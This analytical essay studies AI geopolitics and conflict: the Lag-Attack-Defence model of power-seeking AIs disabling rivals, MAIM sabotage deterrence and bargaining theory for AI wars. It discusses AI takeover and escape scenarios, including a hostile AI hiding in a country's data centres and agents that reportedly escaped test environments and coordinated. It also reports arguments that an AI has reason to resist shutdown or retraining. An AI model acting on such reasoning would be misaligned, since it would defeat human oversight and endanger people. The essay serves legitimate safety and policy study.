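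Safeguards could allow a wider release if they blocked attacks without blocking defence. In June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Attacks are hard to block selectively because a maintainer in Ghana and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw and prove that it can be exploited. Checking who is asking helps, but it favours companies with lawyers, references and a long record over a volunteer who maintains an important program alone.

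Helping defenders fix software flaws is less risky than giving them wider access to AI models, because they can install a fix without having a model that could write an attack. Anthropic is discussing with outside groups how to expand the review and repair of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Rich countries could also pay for engineers, replacement equipment and long-term updates to old devices in poorer countries, which would cover local work that better models would not get done. The obvious weakness is funding, because donors may prefer announcing a new AI centre to spending ten years replacing card readers.

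Automatic updates can make up for a shortage of staff, but they make many machines depend on one supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Similarly, when a government moves its systems to a large American cloud company, the company's engineers install fixes within hours, but the government loses some control over systems it cannot do without. For a small country facing frequent attacks, the faster fixes may still be worth that loss of control.

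None of these measures guarantees that the least protected countries will be secure. Rich countries have a selfish reason to help poor ones secure their data centres, since a hostile AI would look for the easiest place to hide and could attack rich countries from there. But equipment and training do not help much when the government wants the AI to stay. A ruler who has made a deal with a hostile system may accept foreign aid to secure the data centre and still leave the system running.

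## Whether one AI system would dominate or several would coexist

A hostile AI that found a willing host country would still have to deal with other AI systems, some of them perhaps stronger. An outcome is *unipolar* if one dominant power or AI system shapes the future, and *multipolar* if several do.

The contenders for dominance may be states that use AI, or AI systems with aims of their own. If the United States used obedient AI to dominate China, the outcome would be unipolar among states even if the United States ran thousands of separate systems. If an AI escaped from an American company and disabled every rival system, the outcome would also be unipolar, but the United States would have lost along with everyone else.

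### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between two AI systems that seek power for themselves. The leader has a reason to disable any rival that could later get in its way, so the follower has a reason to protect itself as soon as it can. The result depends on four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it acts freely and can plan an attack or a defence.
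- *Lag time* (LT) is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* (AT) is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival.
- *Defence time* (DT) is how long the follower needs, after its own takeoff, to complete a defence.

The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The follower is safe once the lag, its takeoff time and its defence time have passed. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins if

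AT < LT + DT

A takeoff of one week and a takeoff of ten years therefore produce the same winner if the lag, the attack time and the defence time stay the same. Suppose the lag is 20 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 5. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the follower is ready on day 25 and survives. If its defence takes 15 days, it is ready on day 35 and loses, even though it can defend twice as fast as the leader can attack.

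The simplest version of the model makes eight assumptions:

- There are only two AIs.
- Each knows which of them is ahead.
- The leader can attack but not defend, and the follower can defend but not attack.
- Each acts as soon as it can.
- An attack always beats a rival with no completed defence and never beats one that has finished.
- The contest has only one round.
- Neither AI knows what the other has decided to do.
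- The two cannot make a deal.

### Two examples with opposite results

Nobody knows the three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into a probability. In one example, somebody expects the lag to last months while attack and defence take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orderings:

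| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Perhaps |

The leader always wins if either the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. The four rows where this happens add up to 92%. If the attack takes longest, the leader wins only when the lag and defence together take longer than the attack. The guesses are therefore consistent with a probability of a unipolar outcome anywhere from 92% to 100%.

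In the other example, each time follows a bell curve. The lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days (the units are arbitrary). On average the follower finishes its defence 12 days before the attack, and the standard deviation of this gap is about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the gap is at least 2.75 or so standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of 0.003.

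That small probability depends on how uncertain the guesses are. In the table, the average attack stays at 30 days and the average defence at 3 days, while the lag and the uncertainty vary. Only the 0.3% figure comes from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein.

| Average lag | Leader wins, if lag and attack each have a standard deviation of 3 days | Leader wins, if each has a standard deviation of 10 days |
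|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.3% | 20% |
| 20 days | 5% | 31% |
| 27 days | 50% | 50% |
| 35 days | 97% | 71% |

No one can know the attack time of a future AI to within a few days, so the right-hand column is more realistic, though even that is probably too precise.

### The gaps between developers in 2026

Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models. If the follower lagged the leader by that long, any attack that took less than seven months would succeed, however quickly the follower could defend itself once it caught up.

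The gaps between the leading American companies look much shorter, since OpenAI's security model soon followed Anthropic's Mythos and the two companies separately discovered the encryption weaknesses. If a rival were one month behind and needed another month to build a defence, an attack would have to succeed in less than two months. The rival most likely to survive the first powerful American AI may therefore be another American AI, in which case power would be divided among AI systems but still concentrated in one country.

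These gaps are a rough guide at best. They are measured between systems that companies have chosen to release or discuss, and today's systems lack the ability to disable a rival permanently, which the model assumes.

Attack time is even harder to estimate. Breaking into a rival's computers might take days, but hunting down every copy of its AI in data centres on several continents would take longer. If the leader first had to build factories and armed robots, it might need years, and a seven-month lag would no longer decide the outcome.

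### Dropping the assumptions

A leading AI that weighs its options will attack a follower only if it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving the follower alone. Suppose the leader values victory at 100 points, leaving the follower alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. If retaliation would make a failed attack worth −1,000 points, the leader needs to be more than 95% sure of winning. But if failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

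The follower, by contrast, should almost always defend, because losing everything is much worse than wasting some effort. Letting the follower attack as well changes little, since the leader may strike while the follower prepares.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes both AIs more cautious, because an AI that may be behind is less likely to win and more likely to need a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AI systems less information about one another. This would be hard to do while also inspecting the systems and publishing test results, which people need for other reasons.

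More rivals also make domination harder. If a leader had a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would beat all five only 59% of the time. But if all five ran the same software, one attack might work on all of them.

Slowing everyone down can help the follower. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower lags the leader by 51 days. The follower's defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarce computing power makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the defence is ready on day 126 and the attack takes 150 days, so the follower survives. Faster AI helps the leader if the lag stays the same. Human engineers could also give the follower a head start by fixing its software flaws in advance, as the partners in Project Glasswing have been doing for ordinary software.

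Takeoff time matters again if it differs between the two AIs. Safety work might slow an aligned system down, a disadvantage that researchers call an *alignment tax*. If a careful developer starts 30 days earlier but its AI takes 60 days longer to take off, the careless developer's AI leads by 30 days.

The shape of the takeoff could matter too, as Bostrom argued in 2014. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote his example, in which an AI takes nine months to go from human level to a crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement. It then takes three more months to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead has a strong superintelligence in month 12, while its rival reaches the crossover point only in month 15. This gap in capability is irrelevant in the simple model, where a completed defence stops any attacker. But Bostrom's objection seems right for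 most real conflicts, because a defence that stops an equal may not stop a far more capable opponent.

The assumption that the AIs cannot make a deal is also open to doubt. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that a leader could take concessions from the follower and attack anyway. If AIs could bind themselves to an agreement, they might coexist peacefully. They might also act together so closely that people would again face a single power.

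### Whether people would be safer with several AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligent AIs would be safer for people than one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Those AIs could advocate for people, who might also gain influence by joining a larger coalition, as small states do.

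Whether this is an improvement depends on how many allies people need. The next table illustrates this with an added example of 100 equally powerful AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Aligned AIs that people need | Chance of having enough among 100 | Chance that a single dominant AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 10% |
| 10 | 55% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% |

People should much prefer 100 AIs to one if they need only five of them as allies, but if they need twenty, they are about fifty times better off taking a chance on a single AI.

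The argument also weakens as alignment improves. If each AI had a 90% chance of being aligned, a single AI would probably be safe, while a population of 100 would contain about ten hostile ones. Where attack is easy, as it may be with engineered pathogens, even one of those ten could do enormous harm.

AIs may also share flaws, because developers use similar training methods and much of the same data, and a large population of AIs could consist mostly of copies of a few models. In the extreme case, either all 100 AIs are aligned or none are, and people have the same 10% chance of a good outcome as they would with one AI. More varied designs would make shared flaws less likely, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that they could also make it harder to align every system with the same method.

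Unaligned AIs with different goals might still cooperate against people, because their goals could all require the land and energy that people use. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in July 2026 coordinated with each other, but they all came from one developer, so the incident is better evidence about related systems than about rivals.

The comparison with small states is also weak. Small states have influence partly because larger ones want their votes, ports or minerals. People could at first offer AIs the use of factories and power stations, but they would have much less to offer once the AIs could build their own.

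Finally, wars between AIs could kill bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if AIs fought often, gambling on a single AI might be safer. If wars between AIs had a 20% chance of wiping people out in each decade, people would have an 11% chance of surviving a century, about the same as their chance with a single AI. Conflict would also endanger some regions more than others, since data centres and power stations would be likely targets.

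One advantage of having several AIs is that a single alignment failure does not have to be final. But this helps only if the systems fail for different reasons and some of the aligned ones are strong enough to protect people.

### Deterring states by threatening sabotage

States that fall behind in AI could fear that a rival will soon be able to disable them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI project behind it. They called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

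China and the United States would each have a reason to stop the other's superintelligence project, whether or not the country building it could control the result. If each expects the other to intervene, neither gains much by racing ahead.

The sabotage would start small, for instance with a secretly spoiled training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and power supplies, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. The main *red line*, the activity that triggers a response, would be large numbers of AIs doing AI research with no people involved.

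Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such sabotage is feasible. Large data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, many AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that the threatened country acts before it has lost, instead of retaliating afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why retaliation might not work in an AI race. A nuclear first strike is worth trying only if the prize is larger than

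V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can fire, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 1,000, I is 10 and π is 10%, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. Retaliation keeps the peace because it makes that threshold so high. A country that loses an AI race may have no way to retaliate. It cannot protect itself by staying out of the race either, since it still suffers if the winner loses control.

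The assumption that the loser could not retaliate may be too strong. Delaney points out that states can keep nuclear command systems off the internet, and thinks that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads that could still be launched. A country that trusted its warheads to survive would have less reason to sabotage a rival.

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, with the United States in the lead, and puts a probability on each:

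| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The result depends heavily on the guesses, and would be 51% if each were 80% and 13% if each were 50%. But Delaney's numbers still show that a plan can be likely to fail even when each step will probably work.

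### Detection and timing

A threat to sabotage dangerous AI projects is useful only if each side can recognise such projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that spies may count chips and data centres but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because it needed less computing power than they expected. Mistaking a harmless project for a threat is just as dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for ordinary cloud computing, the United States might take this for a race to superintelligence.

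Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a spy agency watches 20 projects, one of which is dangerous, and judges each correctly 90% of the time. On average it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. An attack on the wrong data centre could start the conflict that deterrence was meant to prevent.

Inspections could help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the proposal is circular. A state needs a believable threat to enforce the red line before it can get inspections, but it needs inspections to know when someone has crossed that line.

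The red line may also come too late. To stop a project, a rival has to detect it, decide to act and carry out the sabotage before the leader gains a decisive advantage. If these steps take 60, 20 and 10 days, sabotage could stop a project that would take six months to gain that advantage, but not one that would take a month. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. MIRI doubts that anyone can count on this, and adds that a country could automate its research gradually, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

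Vague red lines can still deter. Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified which attacks would bring a nuclear response. But an attack that shuts down a grid is obvious, while a company that automates the last tenth of its research may look the same from outside as it did the week before.

MIRI suggests earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in one place. Spies and satellites can monitor chip factories more easily than they can monitor algorithms, and countries would have years instead of weeks to respond to a violation. But everyone, including countries that had no part in the race, would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

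### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Cyberattacks might be too weak to stop a determined state's AI project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restart from the last good one. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed them but did not stop them. These were only a few games, and real governments might be more cautious.

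Stronger attacks bring a greater risk of war. Soon after MAIM was published, three RAND researchers criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They argued that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. If leaders did believe it, each would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might strike first out of fear. Mazarr later summarised these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

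Better security could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might therefore want AI companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. That would be a strange request, because criminals or other states could steal the companies' models.

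The RAND researchers also question whether sabotage is much of a punishment. A country that ignores the threat risks losing only the AI project it would have given up by obeying, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that kept going would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. They add that the danger comes from the race itself, and that states would be tempted to attack one another's projects with or without written rules.

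This last reply is good, but it supports clearer communication more than it supports the threat of attack. States can discuss what alarms them, allow inspections and keep data centres away from cities without threatening to attack. A state could also reverse MAIM's threat by threatening to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Seth Baum and colleagues, who suggested in 2022 that such threats could let rival AI powers coexist.

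Countries outside the race could suffer in either case. A rival might see less danger in striking an American company's data centre in Malaysia than one in Texas. Countries with weak AI programmes could also start the conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Mutual restraint

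Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also gather intelligence on the other's progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr considers this resilience the most important part. A country could spread out its data centres, protect its power grid and keep the ability to retaliate after an attack, so that nobody could expect to win by striking first.

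Mazarr thinks this is closer than MAIM to what kept the nuclear peace, because each superpower knew that the other could survive a first strike and hit back. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States prepare for whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr's plan depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly. If superintelligence arrives through thousands of small steps, and a lead in software takes years to become a lead in weapons or factories, neither country faces a single moment when it must act or lose. But if automated research produced an overwhelming advantage within months, the countries might not keep a promise of restraint once they learned of it. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

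Resilience also makes cheating easier to hide. Scattered, concealed and well-protected data centres are harder to attack but also harder to inspect, so a rival would have more trouble telling a cautious country from one preparing to break away. A plan to withstand the transition also does nothing to stop either country from building a system it cannot control.

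## Why AI systems might fight rather than settle

The Lag-Attack-Defence model assumes that rival AIs cannot make a deal. If they can, it is less obvious why they would ever fight. War destroys part of what both sides want, so both should prefer an agreement that reflects their chances of winning and avoids the damage. Wars between states pose the same puzzle, and Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the most common explanations do not solve it. For example, a state's expected gain from a war does not explain why it could not gain more by negotiating.

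### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two sides with $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each side can expect $30 from war on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

In general, suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. Both sides then prefer peace whenever A's share is between

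p − a and p + b

This interval is the *bargaining range*, and it exists however unequal the two sides are. If A has a 90% chance of winning and war would do 0.05 of damage to each side, both prefer a deal that gives A between 0.85 and 0.95. A much stronger AI could therefore demand nearly everything, but it would still do better to negotiate than to fight. The range is as wide as the total damage, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

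Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. First, both sides must recognise that there is one true chance of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. If each side in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would hold out for $80 and no split would satisfy both. Second, neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. Third, the prize must be divisible, but rivals can share even a prize that can't be split by making payments, trading concessions on other issues or drawing lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery could still start a war, and Powell (2006) argues that rivals fight over indivisible prizes because they can't make a binding promise.

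### When one side is about to become stronger

Two sides can agree on the odds and still fight if one of them will soon be much stronger. In an example with invented numbers, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of five periods. A would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 from the second period on, because B is about to finish training a better AI. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in every remaining period, and the damage reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period.

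Fighting now gives A an average of 0.6 a period, or 3.0 over five periods. If A stays at peace, B can offer it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. After that, B would rather fight than let A have more than 0.4 a period (0.3 + 0.1). A can therefore expect at most 1 + 4 × 0.4, or 2.6, from peace, so it attacks.

Fighting leaves both sides worse off. If B could bind itself to let A keep 0.7 in every period, A would get 3.5 instead of 3.0 and B would get 1.5 instead of 1.0. B would promise this today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise in the second period. Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fights because it expects to have to accept worse peace terms later, even if it does not fear a later attack.

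A slower shift can remove the problem. Suppose A's chance of winning instead falls by 0.1 a period, from 0.7 to 0.3. B can then make offers to A of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over the five periods. The total is 3.0, so A loses nothing by staying at peace. B does not have to promise anything, because A could still fight on nearly the same terms if the next offer was too low. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual shift. AI could make sudden shifts more common, since a developer can put a new model to work within days, while an army takes years to build.

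A large advantage to whoever strikes first can also rule out a settlement. Suppose A and B are equally strong and dispute a prize worth 1, but whichever attacks first wins 70% of the time. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, each can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize gives both that much. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly valued striking first, they did not conclude that one side would attack whatever the diplomats agreed. A smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other disagreements more likely to lead to war.

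### Four causes of conflict between AIs

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni adapted Fearon's theory to AI. They sorted the causes of conflict into private information, an inability to make binding promises, miscoordination, and preferences that favour conflict. They believe the first three cover nearly every case in which rational AIs would fight even though they all preferred another outcome.

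Private information can lead AI systems to fight when one of them cannot safely reveal its strength. Suppose an American AI has secretly found flaws in a Chinese AI's computers. It could prove its strength by describing the flaws, but the Chinese AI would then fix them. If it keeps quiet, the Chinese AI may underestimate it and refuse a reasonable offer. Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders underestimated the Japanese army, and Japan could not correct them without revealing how it planned to win.

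In the five-period example, war breaks out because the parties cannot make binding promises. This problem is especially hard to overcome when the prize is itself a source of power. If two AIs divide a stock of chips, the one that gets more can train a stronger successor and demand a larger share next time.

Miscoordination can happen when each AI commits to a demand before it knows what the other has done. Suppose two AIs have $100 to divide, and each can either stay flexible or commit to accepting no less than $65. Two flexible AIs get $50 each. A flexible AI that meets a committed one accepts $35. If both commit, they fight, which is worth $30 to each. An AI that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of staying flexible can expect $51 from committing and $44 from staying flexible, so it commits. If both reason this way, they fight, even though both would have preferred to split the money evenly.

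Finally, an AI's preferences may make fighting more attractive. Suppose each side in Fearon's $100 example values a $2 loss to its rival as highly as a $1 gain of its own. The range of acceptable splits then shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. Training could produce such spite by accident. If a developer trains several AIs together and keeps only the one with the highest score, an AI can survive by lowering the others' scores. Clifton and his co-authors think it unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that it lost nothing overall by fighting, but milder spite or a taste for risk would make a deal harder to reach whenever one of the other causes was present.

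None of these causes makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what would make AI conflict more likely than for predicting whether it will happen.

### Whether AIs could inspect each other

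AIs may have ways to build trust that people lack. An AI could let a rival examine a copy of it until the rival was satisfied that the AI would keep its promises. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, and give it whatever they were arguing about.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could work in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which both players would gain by cooperating but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In his version, each player submits a program that can read the other's program. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither player can gain by switching to one that cheats, because the other program would detect the difference and cheat too.

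However, showing a rival everything can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. The second country could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose the first country would gain 5 by attacking the right place and lose 10 by attacking the wrong one. Without inspection, it would have to guess and would lose 2.5 on average, so it leaves the weak point alone. With inspection, it would attack and gain 5. The second country therefore refuses the inspectors, and the first may start a war because it wrongly thinks its opponent is weak.

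DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side uses a program that reveals its secrets only if the other side's program will do the same and keep to an agreed settlement. They prove that AIs with this ability can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it could guarantee on its own, and that nobody could then gain by changing programs alone. (An outcome is efficient if no other would make one side better off without making another worse off.)

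In one version, each program decides what to do by simulating the other, which could go on forever because the other is simulating it too. The programs avoid this endless loop by sometimes cooperating without running the simulation, which lets a program that cheats gain a little. Another version puts copies of the two AIs in a sealed computer, where they can read each other completely. The computer reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose, and deletes everything if a copy tries to send out more.

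The proof shows that peaceful agreements would be available, but the AIs would still have to settle on one of them. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough to use the method. An AI would have to prove that it runs the code it shows. Systems from two different developers might be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it.

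Even if such methods become possible, Clifton and his co-authors give three reasons why AIs might not use them. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stopped to do it could fall fatally behind a rival that did not. Early AIs might also be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect one another. By 2026, AI models could find flaws in every major operating system, but nobody could reliably read a model's intentions from its parameters, so the ability to attack may be arriving dangerously ahead of the ability to inspect. Finally, some systems may always be too complicated to check. The only way to learn how readily a vast AI civilisation would fight might be to run simulations of it that need a lot of computing power.

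Partial progress could make matters worse, because an AI whose threats became more believable might make more of them and would have to carry some of them out.

### Commitments made too early

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how AIs could end up fighting even if they can make fully believable commitments and have no secrets about their strength. In the model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, such as compute. Before they negotiate, each can bind itself to a bargaining procedure, find out what the other has committed to, or spend time preparing. Negotiation starts once each knows the other's procedure.

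These procedures can be more subtle than a fixed demand. Alice might demand everything if it can prove that Bob would eventually give way, and otherwise accept no less than half. But if Bob has bound itself to take at least 70%, the two demands are incompatible, and each AI does whatever it planned to do if talks failed, which might be to walk away or attack.

Alice may even prefer not to know what Bob has done. If Bob expects Alice to hear about a tough commitment and back down, Bob has a reason to make one. Alice can remove that reason by refusing to look until it has made its own commitment. But if Bob does the same, both commit without knowing what the other has done.

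Much of game theory studies equilibria, in which each player's plan is the best reply to what the others actually do. DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume that AIs will reach one. This seems reasonable for two powerful systems that have never met, since each may guess wrong about the other. The model leaves out developers' choices and the effect of an AI's reputation on later deals, both of which might encourage caution. It therefore offers little evidence of how often AIs would fail to settle.

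AIs could reduce the danger by agreeing on a fallback, such as a second round of bargaining under different rules if their first demands clash. Another proposal is to give an AI a *surrogate goal*, by training it to take a threat to do something harmless as seriously as a threat to hurt its users. Clifton and his co-authors give the example of a threat to simulate clouds. An enemy could then put as much pressure on the AI by threatening to simulate clouds as by threatening people, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody.

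### AIs loyal to rival states

Alignment would remove some causes of war, such as an AI that became spiteful in training. But AIs that faithfully served rival governments would take on those governments' disputes. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe.

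Aligned AIs might also disagree about what is fair. Suppose one plan for sharing a resource gives America 8 and China 3, while another gives each of them 5. An American AI might favour the first plan because its total is higher, and a Chinese AI might favour the second because it is equal. If each AI refuses offers it considers unfair so that nobody can exploit it, they may end up with neither plan.

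People raised in different societies already differ in this way. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Torges cites a study of fifteen small-scale societies in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. AIs from different developers might similarly learn different standards. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies in which people from different cultures played each other did not carefully rule out distrust of strangers as an explanation.

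If this is left to more capable AIs, they will first have to bargain over the rule for choosing a fair division, because any rule favours somebody. Torges argues that today's developers are better placed to agree, because they do not yet know whose AI would benefit from which rule. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together, but each developer may still hold out for the arrangement it likes best.

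*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs serving people with conflicting aims would act too quickly for any existing human institution to settle their disputes. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* replies that each leader would have superhuman advice, and that a well-designed AI would warn its user before carrying out a disastrous order.

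Good advice would help most with wars that start from a misunderstanding. It might not prevent the war in the five-period example, where an honest adviser would tell A that attacking now is its best option. B's adviser could help more by finding a way for B to make a binding commitment, perhaps by letting A monitor its data centres or by delaying the new model. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) concludes that alignment alone would not always prevent wars that an AI's own users would reject on reflection. An AI can ask its government before doing anything irreversible, but officials may have only minutes to answer and may approve the action.

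### War between AIs and people

Goldstein applies the same theory to a war between people and AIs that have roughly human-level power but different goals. The theory would not cover a far stronger AI, because such an AI would have no need to bargain with people.

People and AIs would probably disagree about who would win. Nobody has fought such a war, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how it would do in one. People might also assume that machines will always obey. In Fearon's $100 example, people who were certain of victory would demand at least $80. An AI that correctly put the odds at 50% would want at least $30, so no split of the $100 would satisfy both.

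AI's rapid progress would also shift power, and people might attack while they still could. Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power, because an AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off switch, and people would be weaker if they let it improve itself.

A war might be hard to limit once it started. Armies often hold back at lines that both sides recognise, such as a river, a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein gives an example in which a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will. An AI might have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return, so neither side would have much reason to expect restraint.

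Goldstein suggests creating some of the missing similarities, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. This would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give the AIs a base. His other suggestions include better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and more trade between AIs and people.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that current law puts people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer can legally shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the developer's, so the AI has a reason to resist. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue. But if AIs could own property and make contracts, they could trade with people in small, enforceable deals, such as a new medicine in return for some compute. Both sides would then lose future trade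 by going to war.

This argument depends on people having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave less valuable tasks to them and spend its own time on more valuable ones. The AI would then have a reason to trade with people, but it might gain more by taking the land and energy they use. Trade is therefore likely to protect people best while the two sides are still fairly evenly matched.

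### Where the damage would fall

Regions that own none of the competing AIs could suffer heavily in such a war, and their suffering might do little to prevent it. Fearon mentions that leaders may order a war because soldiers and citizens will suffer the harm, though his theory sets this aside. Leaders may disregard harm to other countries for the same reason. Suppose half of each side's $20 cost in his example fell on other countries. Each side would then count only $10, and the range of acceptable splits would shrink from $30–$70 to $40–$60. The war would be just as destructive, but the two sides would have less reason to avoid it.

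When rival powers limit a war to protect themselves, the fighting can move to other countries. In the Korean War, the United States and China fought each other in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory. Some two million or more Koreans died, compared with about 36,000 Americans. Strikes on data centres that rival AI powers use in countries such as Malaysia could follow the same pattern. Goldstein points out that data centres may be inside cities, so even a strike aimed only at computers could kill many civilians.

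Distance would protect countries less than it used to. Armies become weaker as they move away from home, but an attack through computer networks can reach New Zealand as easily as a neighbouring country. Such attacks are also hard to contain. In 2017, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Countries that install security updates slowly would probably suffer most if an attack by one AI on another spread in the same way.

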